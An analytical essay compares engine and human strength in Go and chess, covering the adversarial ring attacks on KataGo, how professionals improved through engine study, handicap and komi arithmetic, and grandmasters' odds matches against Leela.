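The second adversary exploits a real weakness in KataGo's play. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's own groups, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, far more than KataGo needs to be superhuman, the adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games. It still won 72% when KataGo had 10 million visits. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

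Neither adversary program is good at Go. The results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, since amateurs beat both adversaries, they beat KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the attack and used it to beat superhuman engines without help from a computer. The attack also works on several other engines, although the researchers trained it only against KataGo.

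KataGo's developers began training against the attack in December 2022. They started a small share of the practice games, first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions that contained such rings. The new networks defended well against the original adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence against newly trained adversaries and tried two other defences.

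| KataGo version | Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No training against rings | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 | No training against rings | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Practice positions with rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | The same, for longer | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | The same, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Tseng and colleagues' own | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
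| Tseng and colleagues' own | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The last two rows are for different adversaries. In each of the nine rounds, the researchers trained an adversary against KataGo and then trained KataGo against that adversary. The final version of KataGo easily beat every earlier adversary but not new ones. The adversary in the 81% row needed less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended version. Most of the new attacks still used rings, but with differences that a human would hardly notice and that KataGo had not learned to handle.

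In the one new attack, an adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo played as if it could take a stone back, but the superko rule forbade it, and one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life.

For the remaining defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a transformer, which played at a professional level but had the same weakness. KataGo's own switch to transformers in 2026 is therefore unlikely to fix the weakness by itself, although the extra practice positions may have helped since. The newest network in these tests is nearly two years older than the strongest one available when Shin played, so Morse may be right that the weakness is now largely gone. But earlier versions had also looked safe until someone trained a new adversary.

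These results concern worst-case strength, which is how well an engine does against the opponent it handles worst. Elo ratings and handicap games measure average strength against opponents who are simply trying to play well. Game theorists measure the worst case by exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent can get than it would get against perfect play, so a perfect player's exploitability is zero. Wang and colleagues showed that KataGo's was large, since an opponent could win nearly every game from a fairly even starting position.

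A large worst-case weakness does not necessarily make an engine much worse in ordinary games. Rings of this kind rarely appear unless a player tries to make them. The distance between KataGo and perfect play depends partly on which perfect moves the opponent chooses, because a perfect player who happened to make a ring could win a hundred points but would otherwise gain nothing from the flaw.

### Why the perfect player may not give the most stones

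Perfect play doesn't determine a single number of stones that a professional would need, although professionals who guessed their handicap against the God of Go assumed that it did. Suppose that God, playing White, gives Shin two stones. If only winning counts, White is lost against correct replies, so all of White's moves are equally good. If the margin counts, which is much more sensible, a perfect player avoids moves that increase the deficit of 18 to 21 points. But several moves may do this, and they are equally good under perfect play even if a professional will answer one easily and is likely to get another wrong.

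A simple equation shows what decides the handicap. If a point loss is the difference between a move and the best move, then

Black's final lead = starting lead − points Black loses + points White loses

In Shin's third game the lead fell from 18.5 points to 11.5, so he lost 7 more points than KataGo did. He might have lost 7 and KataGo none, or he might have lost 12 and KataGo 5. In the second case, a perfect player would have made up 12 points if Shin had made the same mistakes, which is KataGo's 5-point distance from perfect play added to Shin's 7-point distance from KataGo.

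The human's losses vary with the opponent, though, because the opponent influences which positions arise. For example, White may have a choice between two moves. The first loses nothing, and professionals lose an average of 0.2 points in answering it. The second loses 1 point against the best reply, but a quarter of professionals miss that reply and lose 12. White gains an average of 0.2 points with the first move and 3 − 1 = 2 points with the second. An opponent who knows how professionals go wrong therefore chooses the second move, although a perfect player would choose the first.

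The player who can give a professional the most stones is therefore the one who maximises the average difference between the professional's losses and their own. That player will do at least as well as a perfect player, since they could always copy the perfect moves, and will usually do better. The adversaries are an extreme case of specialising against one opponent. They exploit KataGo's particular mistakes but play badly against everyone else, so they could not give Shin even one stone.

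No one knows how much an engine could gain by specializing against humans. KataGo's handicap mode isn't based on human mistakes, but a specialized engine could learn to predict them from the millions of human games online and search for moves that lead to them. However, there are far fewer games by top professionals to learn from than by amateurs, and professionals adapt, as Shin did after his first game. A professional who loses to a trick will study it before the next game, while a fixed copy of KataGo can keep losing to the same ring.

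## Has human play come closer to the engines?

Professionals play more like engines than they did before 2017, and they also play better by the engines' own estimates. Most of the measured improvement is in the first 50 moves. The improvement is probably worth a few points per player, well under one handicap stone.

### Scoring a human move

Researchers compare human moves with an engine's by points lost, by the drop in the chance of winning, and by how often the two agree. Point loss is the easiest to relate to handicaps. In *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) record how each move changes KataGo's estimate of the final score. A player whose lead falls from 6 points to 4.5 after a move has lost 1.5 points.

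Most of the large studies use the chance of winning instead. They subtract the chance after the human's move from the chance after the engine's choice. But the same mistake can lower the chance of winning by very different amounts. In an example from Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, a one-point mistake lowers it by about 5 percentage points early in the game and by 50 near the end. When a game is already decided, even a large mistake hardly changes it.

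The match rate is the share of a player's moves that are also the engine's first choice. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, object that it treats all other moves alike, whether slightly inferior or blunders. It also gives no credit for a different move that is just as good. Even a superhuman player would score well below 100%. In four complete games that Egri-Nagy and Törmänen analysed, the strongest KataGo network they tested agreed with its own choice after a search only 58% to 64% of the time.

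All of these scores treat the engine's evaluation as correct. If KataGo rates an inferior move highest, a player who finds the better move appears to lose points, while one who copies the engine does not. Professionals who train with an engine may therefore score better partly because they have learned its mistakes.

For a game played to the end, the difference between the two players' total point losses depends only on the lead at the start and at the end, because the estimates in between cancel. So even a mediocre engine gets that difference right, provided it evaluates the starting position correctly and counts apparent gains as negative losses. But each player's total still depends on the engine, and those totals should fall if both players have improved.

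Researchers analysing a large collection of games also have to keep each search short. Gao gave KataGo only 100 visits per move for his collection of professional games. If the evaluation then changed by more than 5 points or 10 percentage points, KataGo searched again with 1,000 visits. The longer search can correct a false alarm, but it isn't run when the short search misses a serious mistake, so the average loss may be too low.

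Older engines such as Leela Zero also can't adjust for different komi, as Gao, Zhang and Li (2022) point out in *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)*, an expanded version of the same project with 98,525 games. These engines may therefore misjudge who is ahead, but comparing two moves in the same position should remove much of that error.

### Professional play since 1950

The longest series of measurements comes from Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They scored more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game, by comparing the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move an engine would have chosen. According to Scientific American, the quality of play stayed about the same for 66 years and began to climb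 after the AlphaGo matches of 2016 and 2017. Professionals changed their opening style more than once in that time, but by this measure the new styles were no better than the old ones.

The timing suggests that players learned more from using engines than from watching them win. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used Leela Zero to score 1.36 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. The gap to the engine barely changed after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. It clearly narrowed after October 2017, when Leela Zero became freely available and players could use an engine to analyze any position. Players doing military service, who couldn't use engines, showed no improvement, which is good evidence that the others improved by learning from engines and not just through a general trend.

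In their figures, the average loss per move was 3.49 percentage points, but the median was only 1.68, so a minority of bad moves accounts for much of the loss.

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) studied 24,973 games from several countries between 2015 and 2019, focusing on the first 30 moves. They took the turning point to be February 2017, when Leela, a program that preceded Leela Zero, received a neural network and became the first public engine stronger than any human. Before then, the average move was 2.47 percentage points worse than Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards, the gap shrank by an average of 0.756 points, or about 31%. The improvement was about 0.2 points in the first full quarter and grew by 0.12 points each quarter after that. This gradual improvement fits the later date that Minkyu Shin's team found.

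A case of cheating helps show how large the change is. In 2020 a 13-year-old professional secretly used an engine in an online tournament game. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that her first 50 moves in that game were on average 1.02 percentage points worse than the engine's, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other games. The average professional improved by 0.756 points after 2017, more than half of the 1.33 points she gained by cheating. The comparison is rough, because the figure for professionals covers 15 moves per player and hers covers 50, but it suggests that professionals now remember a good deal of what they could have learned by consulting an engine during the game.

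Gao found the same trend using KataGo instead of Leela Zero. After 2016 the average loss fell both in points and in the chance of winning. This makes it less likely that the improvement comes from an oddity of one engine. The evidence isn't fully independent, however, since the two engines learned in similar ways and probably share some mistakes.

### Who improved most

Choi and colleagues split the professionals at the median age, about 27 in early 2017, and found that the younger half improved by 0.20 to 0.27 percentage points more per move than the older half. Players in China and Korea improved more than players in Japan. Interest in AlphaGo had been lower in Japan, and an expert the researchers interviewed said people there regard Go as an art form.

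Weaker professionals also gained slightly more than stronger ones. At its smallest after 2017, the gap to the engine had fallen by 49% for the bottom fifth of players and by 45% for the top tenth. So engines narrowed the differences among professionals somewhat, at least in the opening. This is plausible because the best players used to have the best study partners, and now everybody can study with the same engine.

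The younger half of the players won 53.1% of their games against the older half in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. But the younger players were still maturing and the older ones may have been declining, so engines need not explain all of the change. After adjusting for rank and other differences, Choi and colleagues attributed an increase of 2.4 percentage points to the period after the engines' release. They attributed less than a fifth of that increase to better average moves in the opening.

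### How the openings changed

The best-known change is the early invasion at the 3-3 point. If Black has a single stone on a 4-4 point, near a corner, White can play on the 3-3 point diagonally behind it and live in the corner, while Black gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Professionals used to think the wall was worth more than the corner early in the game, so they waited to invade until other stones had made the wall less useful. Engines often invade within the first few moves, and professionals now do the same.

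Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, measured how quickly such habits changed. They looked at the first eight moves in the first corner where the two sides met, in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The five most common sequences from before 2017 soon became rare. Before 2017, professionals had hardly ever played four of the five sequences that were most common afterwards, and the most popular one rose from almost 0% of games to 18.7%. The new sequences also left the two sides closer to even, by the engine's evaluation.

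Players now choose from far fewer sequences. The four most common made up 8% to 13% of the total for about 15 years, and their share rose to 37% once engines were available. Choi and colleagues also report that a concentration index, the sum of each sequence's squared share, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. Its reciprocal, the number of equally popular sequences that would give the same concentration, fell from about 200 to about 20.

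The strongest professionals adopted the engines' openings most. In 2021 the ten most common sequences made up 66.8% of those chosen by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those chosen by the bottom tenth, up from about 4% and 2.5% in 2003. This is compatible with the finding that weaker players improved more, because a top player can adopt more of the engine's openings and still gain less if his old openings put him at less of a disadvantage.

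It also seems to conflict with the main finding of Shin, Griffiths and colleagues, that players were making more moves that no earlier game contained. *AI makes humans better*, a forum copy of a news report on their study, says 62% of games had innovative strategies in 2016 and 88% did in 2018. Both findings can be true, because a game made of familiar corners can still be new as a whole. If players use only 20 sequences in each corner, the four corners still allow 160,000 combinations, and the order of moves adds many more.

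Some memorised sequences have also become much longer than eight moves. One is Shin Jinseo's "flying knife" in his second game against KataGo. 羊城晚报 calls it 芈氏飞刀, "Mi's flying knife", after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. A player has to know the long variations even if he doesn't intend to play them, since an opponent who has studied them can start one.

### How much is memory?

Players seem to have improved mostly in the opening, where the same positions recur, and much less once each game has become unique. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if they had mainly memorised engine moves. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that the gap fell clearly for moves 1 to 50 but not for moves 51 to 140, although humans lose most to engines in the middle game and so have most to gain there. In Gao's collection, match rates also rose strongly in the first 50 moves and much less afterwards.

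A rough calculation from the figures of Choi and colleagues also suggests that the gains were concentrated in the opening. Younger players improved more than older ones, by an extra 0.203 percentage points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180. Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves and 90 of the first 180, so the extra gain totals 15 × 0.203 = 3.0 over the first 30 moves and 90 × 0.050 = 4.5 over the first 180. That leaves 1.5 for the player's other 75 moves, or 0.02 per move, about a tenth of the rate in the opening. This comparison doesn't measure how much players of all ages improved, but if young players had learned a great deal about the middle game, the difference there would probably be larger.

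Measuring mistakes by the chance of winning may hide some improvement in the middle game. When both sides play the opening well, the game is closer to even at move 50, so each point lost after that lowers the chance of winning more. By the formula used for SAI, the drop from losing a point is about 10% larger when the chance of winning is 50% than when it is 65%. Professionals could therefore be losing a tenth fewer points without showing any progress on this measure. A 30% reduction, like the one in the opening, would still be visible.

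Some evidence suggests that the improvement is more than memorisation. Choi and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The number of errors fell by about 34%, and the largest single drop in a game shrank by about 22%. *AI makes humans better*, the source of the long series, also reports that many of the moves nobody had played before were good. Players can't have memorised those from old games, though they may have seen them while using an engine at home.

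Memory can also improve later play without improving judgement, because time saved in the opening can be used for a decisive fight later. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard corner sequences and more on the rest of the game. The middle-game figures up to 2020 suggest that the extra time hadn't helped much.

Memory and judgement overlap. A player who has seen an engine's answer to a thousand similar positions may choose well in a new one without being able to explain why. Minkyu Shin and colleagues attribute the improvement to players seeing the engine's "reasoning" (its predicted continuations and how it evaluates the alternatives). A reader of an essay by Henrik Karlsson argued that such material could work mainly by training a player's pattern recognition. If so, some of what players learn in the opening should carry over to later positions,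 though apparently it does so slowly.

### Shin Jinseo's training and match rate

Shin Jinseo began using an engine in 2017. In a 2019 interview quoted by Choi and colleagues, he said he looked at the engine's suggested moves, compared other positions and used it to predict opponents' early moves. By 2021 he thought the old custom of replaying a game and discussing the mistakes with other professionals had become almost meaningless, because an engine shows at once where the chance of winning dropped. Live in the Future, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that he still opens KataGo every morning.

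Studying with AI is now normal for professionals. Fanatical Futurist (2026) describes players who try to reproduce the engine's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand them, and says it is essentially impossible to compete without AI. Shin Jinseo may stand out for how much he retains from the engine. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo* quotes Mok Jin-seok, head coach of the Korean national team, as saying that Shin "absorbs its moves better than other pros".

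Data from the Korean Baduk League support the coach's view. Live in the Future reports that Shin Jinseo's moves match the engine's 37.5% of the time, the highest rate among active players, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* also puts his rate at over 37%. Over 108 moves, Shin would choose the engine's move about 40 times and the average professional about 31 times.

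Those nine or ten extra matches can't be converted into points, because some may save a large loss and others may just replace one good move with another. The Korean figures also can't be compared with those from other studies, because the match rate depends on the engine, the number of visits and which moves are counted. Shin, Griffiths and colleagues found that about 40% of professional moves matched their engine, which is more than Shin Jinseo's 37.5%, but they looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. Within the Korean data, presumably everyone faced the same test, so Shin Jinseo's lead of nine percentage points over the average shows that he plays more like the engine than his colleagues do. He also plays better than they do, but the match rate alone doesn't show that.

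### Why ratings can't show whether everyone improved

Shin Jinseo has been first on the Go Ratings website since 2019, according to Go Magic. Live in the Future gives his rating as 3,697 and calls it the highest any human has reached. A record rating among humans can't show that humans now play better than ever.

Elo predicts results only from the difference between two players' ratings. If every professional became 200 points stronger, their results against each other would stay the same, and nobody's rating would change. Shin Jinseo's rating of 3,697 means that he should win about 98% of games against a player rated 3,000. It doesn't show how well a player rated 3,000 plays, or whether such a player would have been a champion in 1990.

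The starting value for new players makes comparisons over time harder still. Gao and colleagues calculated ratings for their whole database and, following Go Ratings, started every player at 3,000. Today's newcomers would start at that number even if they were two stones stronger than those of 1990. Players whose careers overlap connect the two periods, but when a veteran starts losing to newcomers, the results can't show whether he has got worse or they are better than he ever was. Different lists also have different zero points, so a chart by Choi and colleagues that puts the best humans at around 3,800 doesn't mean they are stronger than Shin Jinseo at 3,697.

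Engine scores avoid this problem because they apply the same test to every year, but people can read too much into them. Karlsson wrote that after a few years the weakest professionals were better than the strongest players before AI. The reader who commented on his essay thought he had misinterpreted a graph, and that seems right. The average over all professionals can rise above its old range without the weakest players passing the old champions. The scores also come from early moves, which are the easiest part of modern play to learn. A champion from 2005 would probably lose a few points to a modern professional in the opening, but a few weeks with KataGo might fix that.

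A better test of whether everyone improved would be handicap games against one unchanged engine, repeated every few years with the same komi and time limits.

### From points per move to stones

Move scores can also give a rough idea of the remaining gap between human and engine play. In one online game between strong human players, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen found that each side lost about 0.65 points per move on average. In another game, where they suspected both players of using an engine, the averages were 0.20 and 0.25. Professional games in the Korean data average 216 moves, or about 108 per player.

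| | Points lost per move | Points lost in 108 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Strong human players | 0.65 | 70 |
| Suspected engine users | 0.20–0.25 | 22–27 |
| Difference | 0.40–0.45 | 43–49 |
| Difference that two stones would make up for | 0.17–0.19 | 18–21 |

The two humans together would lose about 140 points in a full game, or about seven times the value of two stones. The game can still end with a margin of half a point, because the winner only has to lose slightly fewer points than the loser. Against an engine, the margin depends on the difference between the human's losses and the engine's. That difference is 43 to 49 points, or about four stones.

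This is well above what the handicap matches suggest. In the third game of their match, Shin Jinseo lost 7 points more than KataGo over about 110 of his own moves, or 0.06 points per move. In the second game, the difference was about 0.1 points per move.

Several things probably make the estimate of four stones too high for a top professional. It comes from a single game, and the players may have been well below that level. The average loss in that game peaked at around 1 point per move before settling at 0.65, which suggests an early fight in which the players lost many points. Two humans in an even game also have no lead to protect, so neither can give up a point or two to simplify the position. However, the suspected engine users may have given up points on purpose in won positions, as engines do, in which case the difference in skill is larger than the table shows.

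Choi and colleagues found that professionals' opening play has improved since 2017 by an average of 0.756 percentage points of win probability on each of 15 moves. In the opening, a point on the board is worth about 5 percentage points in Egri-Nagy and Törmänen's example and about 7 in lightvector's komi tests, so the average improvement is worth about 1.5 to 2.5 points per game. At its peak, the improvement was 1.3 percentage points per move, or about 2.5 to 4 points per game. If moves 31 to 50 improved at that peak rate too, the total would be 4.5 to 6.5 points, which is at most about half a stone.

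The calculation mixes win rates from different engines, and the data end in 2019, so professionals may have gained more since then. But it makes sense that a large change in human openings has had a small effect on the handicap. The new openings save a few points early in the game, and humans lose most of their points to engines later, in positions new to both.

The gap has not clearly narrowed in Fine Art's two-stone games online either. Fine Art won nearly nine in ten of them against professionals in January 2018 and, by Nate Morse's account, still does. Its makers may have improved it over those eight years, in which case the professionals have improved too.

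## Why does the room above human play look different in Go and in chess?

Chess engines overtook humans two decades before Go engines did, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in their 1997 match. But chess has no common unit for measuring the engines' lead. Around the start of 2018, a contributor to pookpooi's thread *The Reign of Ke Jie* wrote that handicap games would show how many stones stronger than humans computers had become, and that chess had no equivalent. Another contributor replied that handicap chess exists but is less common. About two years earlier, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had played four handicap games against the engine Komodo, drawing three and losing one.

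Chess handicaps have since become much better evidence, because a new kind of engine has beaten grandmasters while playing without a knight or even a rook. Such games are especially useful in chess because so many games without a handicap end in draws.

### How draws absorb an advantage

A chess player who is slightly ahead usually can't force checkmate. The engines Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish both display an advantage of 1.00 when White has a 50% chance of winning. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023), that advantage is about what White gains if Black starts without an edge pawn. With a smaller advantage, White probably won't win.

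The current world championship match in Geneva shows the same thing. After nine games the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, led the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, by two wins to none, with seven draws. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026) calls the ninth game the most error-ridden of the match. It ended in a draw after Sindarov missed several chances to win.

In Go, the half point in komi makes even the smallest lead a win, and the score also records the margin. A simple model shows how much difference this makes:

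margin = skill difference + random error

Suppose the random error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the skill difference is measured in the same unit. In Go, the stronger player wins whenever the margin is above zero. In chess, the game is a draw whenever the margin is between −0.84 and 0.84, so two equal players draw 60% of their games. This is the rate that Lichess, a free chess site, uses for players rated 2,600.

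| Skill difference | Go: stronger player wins | Chess: stronger player wins | Chess: draws | Chess: stronger player loses | Chess: score, with draws as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 28% | 59% | 14% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 37% | 54% | 9% | 64% |
| 1 | 84% | 56% | 40% | 3% | 77% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 12% | 0.2% | 94% |

With a skill difference of 1, the stronger player wins 84% of games in Go but only 56% in chess. Most of the chess games the stronger player doesn't win are draws, so their score is still 77%, counting a draw as half a win. The same skill difference corresponds to 290 Elo points in Go and 205 in chess.

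The model is crude, but it gives realistic chess results. In a Lichess example, White is rated 50 points higher and gets the equivalent of another 35 points for moving first. Lichess estimates that White will win 36% of such games, draw 53% and lose 12%. For the same overall score, the model gives 34% wins, 56% draws and 10% losses.

The effect grows as players improve. Suppose two players with a skill difference of 1 both learn to make errors half as large, and the difference between them also halves. In Go, the stronger player still wins 84% of games. In chess, the band of draws is now twice as wide relative to the players' errors, so the stronger player wins 25% of games and draws nearly all the others. The Elo gap between them shrinks from 205 points to 86. Equal players at the new level would draw 91% of their games.

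Chess ratings at the top are close together. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo list the hundredth-best player in the world at 2,638 and only four players above 2,800. Draws are probably not the whole reason, since many players may have similar skill.

Labelle (2016), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, fitted a similar model to human results. He treats the right to count a draw as a win as worth 0.6 pawns, and estimates the value of a pawn in Elo points from the players' rating:

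Elo per pawn = 26.59 × exp(rating / 1020)

A pawn is worth 230 Elo points at a rating of 2,200 and 414 at 2,800. By this formula, two players rated 2,000 draw 31% of their games, two rated 2,800 draw 62%, and two rated 3,600, about the level of the best engines, draw 94%. The last figure is an extrapolation far beyond the human games behind the formula, but frequent draws are also a problem in engine matches, so organisers start games from preset openings that favour one side and have each engine play both colours. My TCEC Experience (2025), a blog about the main engine championship, describes a final that Stockfish won by 17 pairs of games over Leela. In 14 pairs White won both games, so neither engine gained an advantage.

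Chess also has a format without draws, called Armageddon, in which Black wins if the game is drawn. It works like komi but is much less flexible, because Go organisers can set komi to any number of points, while Armageddon always gives Black all the draws. Leela's developers tried it and found that White's chances of winning were too slim between strong engines.

### Komi near perfect play

Even with a well-chosen komi, game results stop separating players once their errors become small enough. If the fair komi under area scoring is 7, Black finishes 7 points ahead under perfect play. A contributor to *AI komi* (2019) points out that White then wins every game by half a point with a komi of 7.5. With a komi of 6.5, Black wins every game by half a point, and with a komi of 7, every game is a tie. In all three cases, two perfect players who alternate colours would each score 50%, as they would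 in chess if every game were drawn.

Under area scoring, a komi between 5 and 7 doesn't give a compromise, because Black's lead is almost always an odd number. Black therefore wins almost all the same games at 5.5 as at 6.5. The exception is when a stand-off leaves an odd number of points to nobody. With one such point, 360 remain, and Black can lead 183–177, which wins at 5.5 and loses at 6.5. This is rare enough that in lightvector's tables for KataGo, Black's chance of winning is 55% at a komi of 5.5 and 56% at 6.5.

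The same tables show how often a komi of 7 would produce ties. On the full board, Black wins 56% of games at a komi of 6.5 and 41% at 7.5, so Black finishes exactly 7 points ahead in 15% of games, which would be ties at a komi of 7. On the 9 by 9 board, the two figures are 70% and 13%, so 57% of games would be ties, about as many as between strong grandmasters in chess. These estimates reflect KataGo's quick training games, and ties should be more common with longer searches. Maharani (2024) describes a full-board game at komi 7 that ended in a tie in *My hand-crafted KataGo (+ AlphaGo Teach) self-play games*. For human professionals, Bill Spight guessed that the rate would be below 5%.

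The full-board figures also show that KataGo isn't perfect. Perfect players would produce the same result every time, but both Black and White win when an engine plays itself (University of Alberta slides, 2024). If 7 is the fair komi, Black's 41% win rate at a komi of 7.5 should fall towards zero as engines improve.

Nothing like this has happened among professionals. *Komi and winrate statistics* predicted that the two colours' results would move apart as players learned from engines. They did, but in Black's favour, with Black winning 49.1% of games in 2021, 53.4% in 2024 and 52.6% in the first part of 2025. The reason is unclear because the figures combine games with different komi, but half a point clearly doesn't decide many human games.

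### Stones and chess pieces as handicaps

After the first half step, each handicap stone adds a similar number of points, and adjusting komi allows handicaps between whole stones. The chess equivalent is odds, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Labelle notes that in the mid-nineteenth century, chess players described their strength by the odds they needed against a master.

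The available steps are uneven. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) values the pawn in front of the king's bishop at 1 and estimates the other handicaps from there:

| Missing piece | Value at the start of the game, in pawns |
|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 |
| Knight | 3 |
| Bishop | 3.5 |
| Rook | 4, perhaps slightly more |
| Queen | 8 |

A rook is worth only one pawn more than a knight, but a queen is worth four pawns more than a rook. The values beginners learn, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, are endgame values.

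Chess players used to fill the gaps between piece handicaps by removing pawns or giving the weaker side extra moves. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) explains why its organisers avoided this. Removing a pawn changes the openings and the pawn structure, and it can help the stronger side bring out its pieces faster, which offsets part of the handicap. The organisers remove only whole pieces, and when they remove a single rook, they always choose the queenside one so that the king can still castle kingside.

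Odds also change what counts as good play in chess. In the thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, M ANSARI recommends trading a bishop for a knight early, and even a rook for a bishop, to simplify the game. Grandmasters have little practice at this. By one account, Nakamura went wrong on the third move of his first game against Komodo. Handicap stones change the opening in Go too, but many players are used to them because Go clubs use them all the time.

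Odds are useful because they start the game outside the band of draws. If a knight is worth 3 pawns and the band extends 0.6 pawns to each side, a human who loses fewer than 2.4 pawns to the engine over the game still wins. A loss of 2.4 to 3.6 pawns gives a draw, and beyond that the engine wins. So an engine can't give a knight to an opponent who is only slightly weaker, however rarely it loses to that opponent in even games.

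### Grandmasters against Leela

For a long time grandmasters could hold their own against engines that played without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that Komodo Dragon, a later version of Komodo, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three such matches against grandmasters. Leela did no better at first. In March 2024 it lost clearly to the Czech grandmaster David Navara while using an ordinary network. Later that year its developers trained a network specifically for games without a knight or rook. The table gives the later results.

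| Date | Human side | Leela plays without | Time for the human | Human wins | Draws | Human losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Fast games | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds per move | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Fast games | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds per move | 2 | 5 | 1 |
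| By April 2025 | Grandmasters in the top 50 | Knight | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 0 | About 27 | About 153 |
| November 2025 | 17 players rated 1,900 to 2,463 | Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | 5 | 8 | 18 |

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares the matches with Navara and Liang, who had almost identical ratings. Navara scored 70% and Liang 32%, and the developers credit the new network for the difference. Larry Kaufman posted the figures for the top 50, who include Fabiano Caruana and Ian Nepomniachtchi, in M ANSARI's thread. Kaufman is a grandmaster who runs the odds versions of Leela on his home computers.

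Nakamura did somewhat better with a larger handicap. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura lost a blitz match 14–2 at knight odds and a later one 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. He also drew a match of even faster games in which Leela had no queen. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score above 50% over 30 blitz games against Leela when it gave up its queen for the opponent's knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that players attempted more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded, scoring 20–14.

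Leela's performance at odds depends heavily on the time limit. At rook odds, it performed like a player rated about 2,900 in blitz against top grandmasters, but like one rated about 2,300 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Kaufman currently estimates that in slow games a player rated 2,600 would break even against Leela at knight odds, and one rated 2,400 at rook odds. The knight estimate is based on few slow games. Benjamin, rated only 2,473, won his match, although Leela improved considerably the following month.

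These results show that an engine can have a lead worth several pawns even when games without odds contain little information about it. They don't show that Leela is several pawns closer to perfect play than a grandmaster, because the odds network is trained to exploit human mistakes and takes risks that a perfect opponent would punish. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where choosing at random protects a player from losing in the long run but also keeps them from exploiting a predictable opponent.

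Labelle's curve gives an idea of how much training on human mistakes helps. On that curve, the gap between ratings of 2,600 and 3,600 is worth slightly less than two pawns, while Kaufman's estimate is a knight, or three pawns. The extra pawn is only a rough measure of what the specialised training adds, because engine and human ratings don't line up exactly and Labelle fitted his curve before the odds networks existed. KataGo had no such training when it gave Shin Jinseo two stones, so its stones are hard to compare with Leela's odds.

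Chess engines also have room to improve. The Spectator describes a game in which Stockfish evaluated the position as a certain win for White, while Leela had already found the defence. Such errors are easy to miss in a table of results because most don't change the outcome of the game.

### How many Elo points is a stone worth?

One could try to compare the two games through Elo ratings instead of handicaps, but for Go this requires converting stones into Elo points, and the conversion rate depends on who is playing. Labelle collected many of the estimates below. The European and KataGo figures come from gennan.

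| Level | Elo points per stone | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 kyu | 50 | Pandanet, a Go server |
| 30 kyu to 5 kyu | 148 | KGS, another server |
| Around amateur 1-dan | 100 | European tournament results |
| Around amateur 7-dan | 200 | European tournament results |
| Amateur 2-dan and above | 226 | KGS |
| All levels | 270 | American Go Association |
| Professionals | 302 | Effect of komi on win rates |
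| KataGo with a few hundred visits | 430 | Effect of a pass on win rates |

The estimates for weaker players differ by a factor of three or more, and Labelle considers the American constant clearly too high for them. But in every source that covers several levels, the value rises with strength. One example is an older rating table in the European Go Database, where each rank is 100 points. A player near the bottom of the scale has a 37.8% chance of beating someone one rank stronger, and a player rated 1,600, or about 5 kyu, has a 31.0% chance. Above 2,700, the level of the strongest amateurs, the table's settings imply a chance of only 19%. Labelle thinks the value rises even faster than this in actual results.

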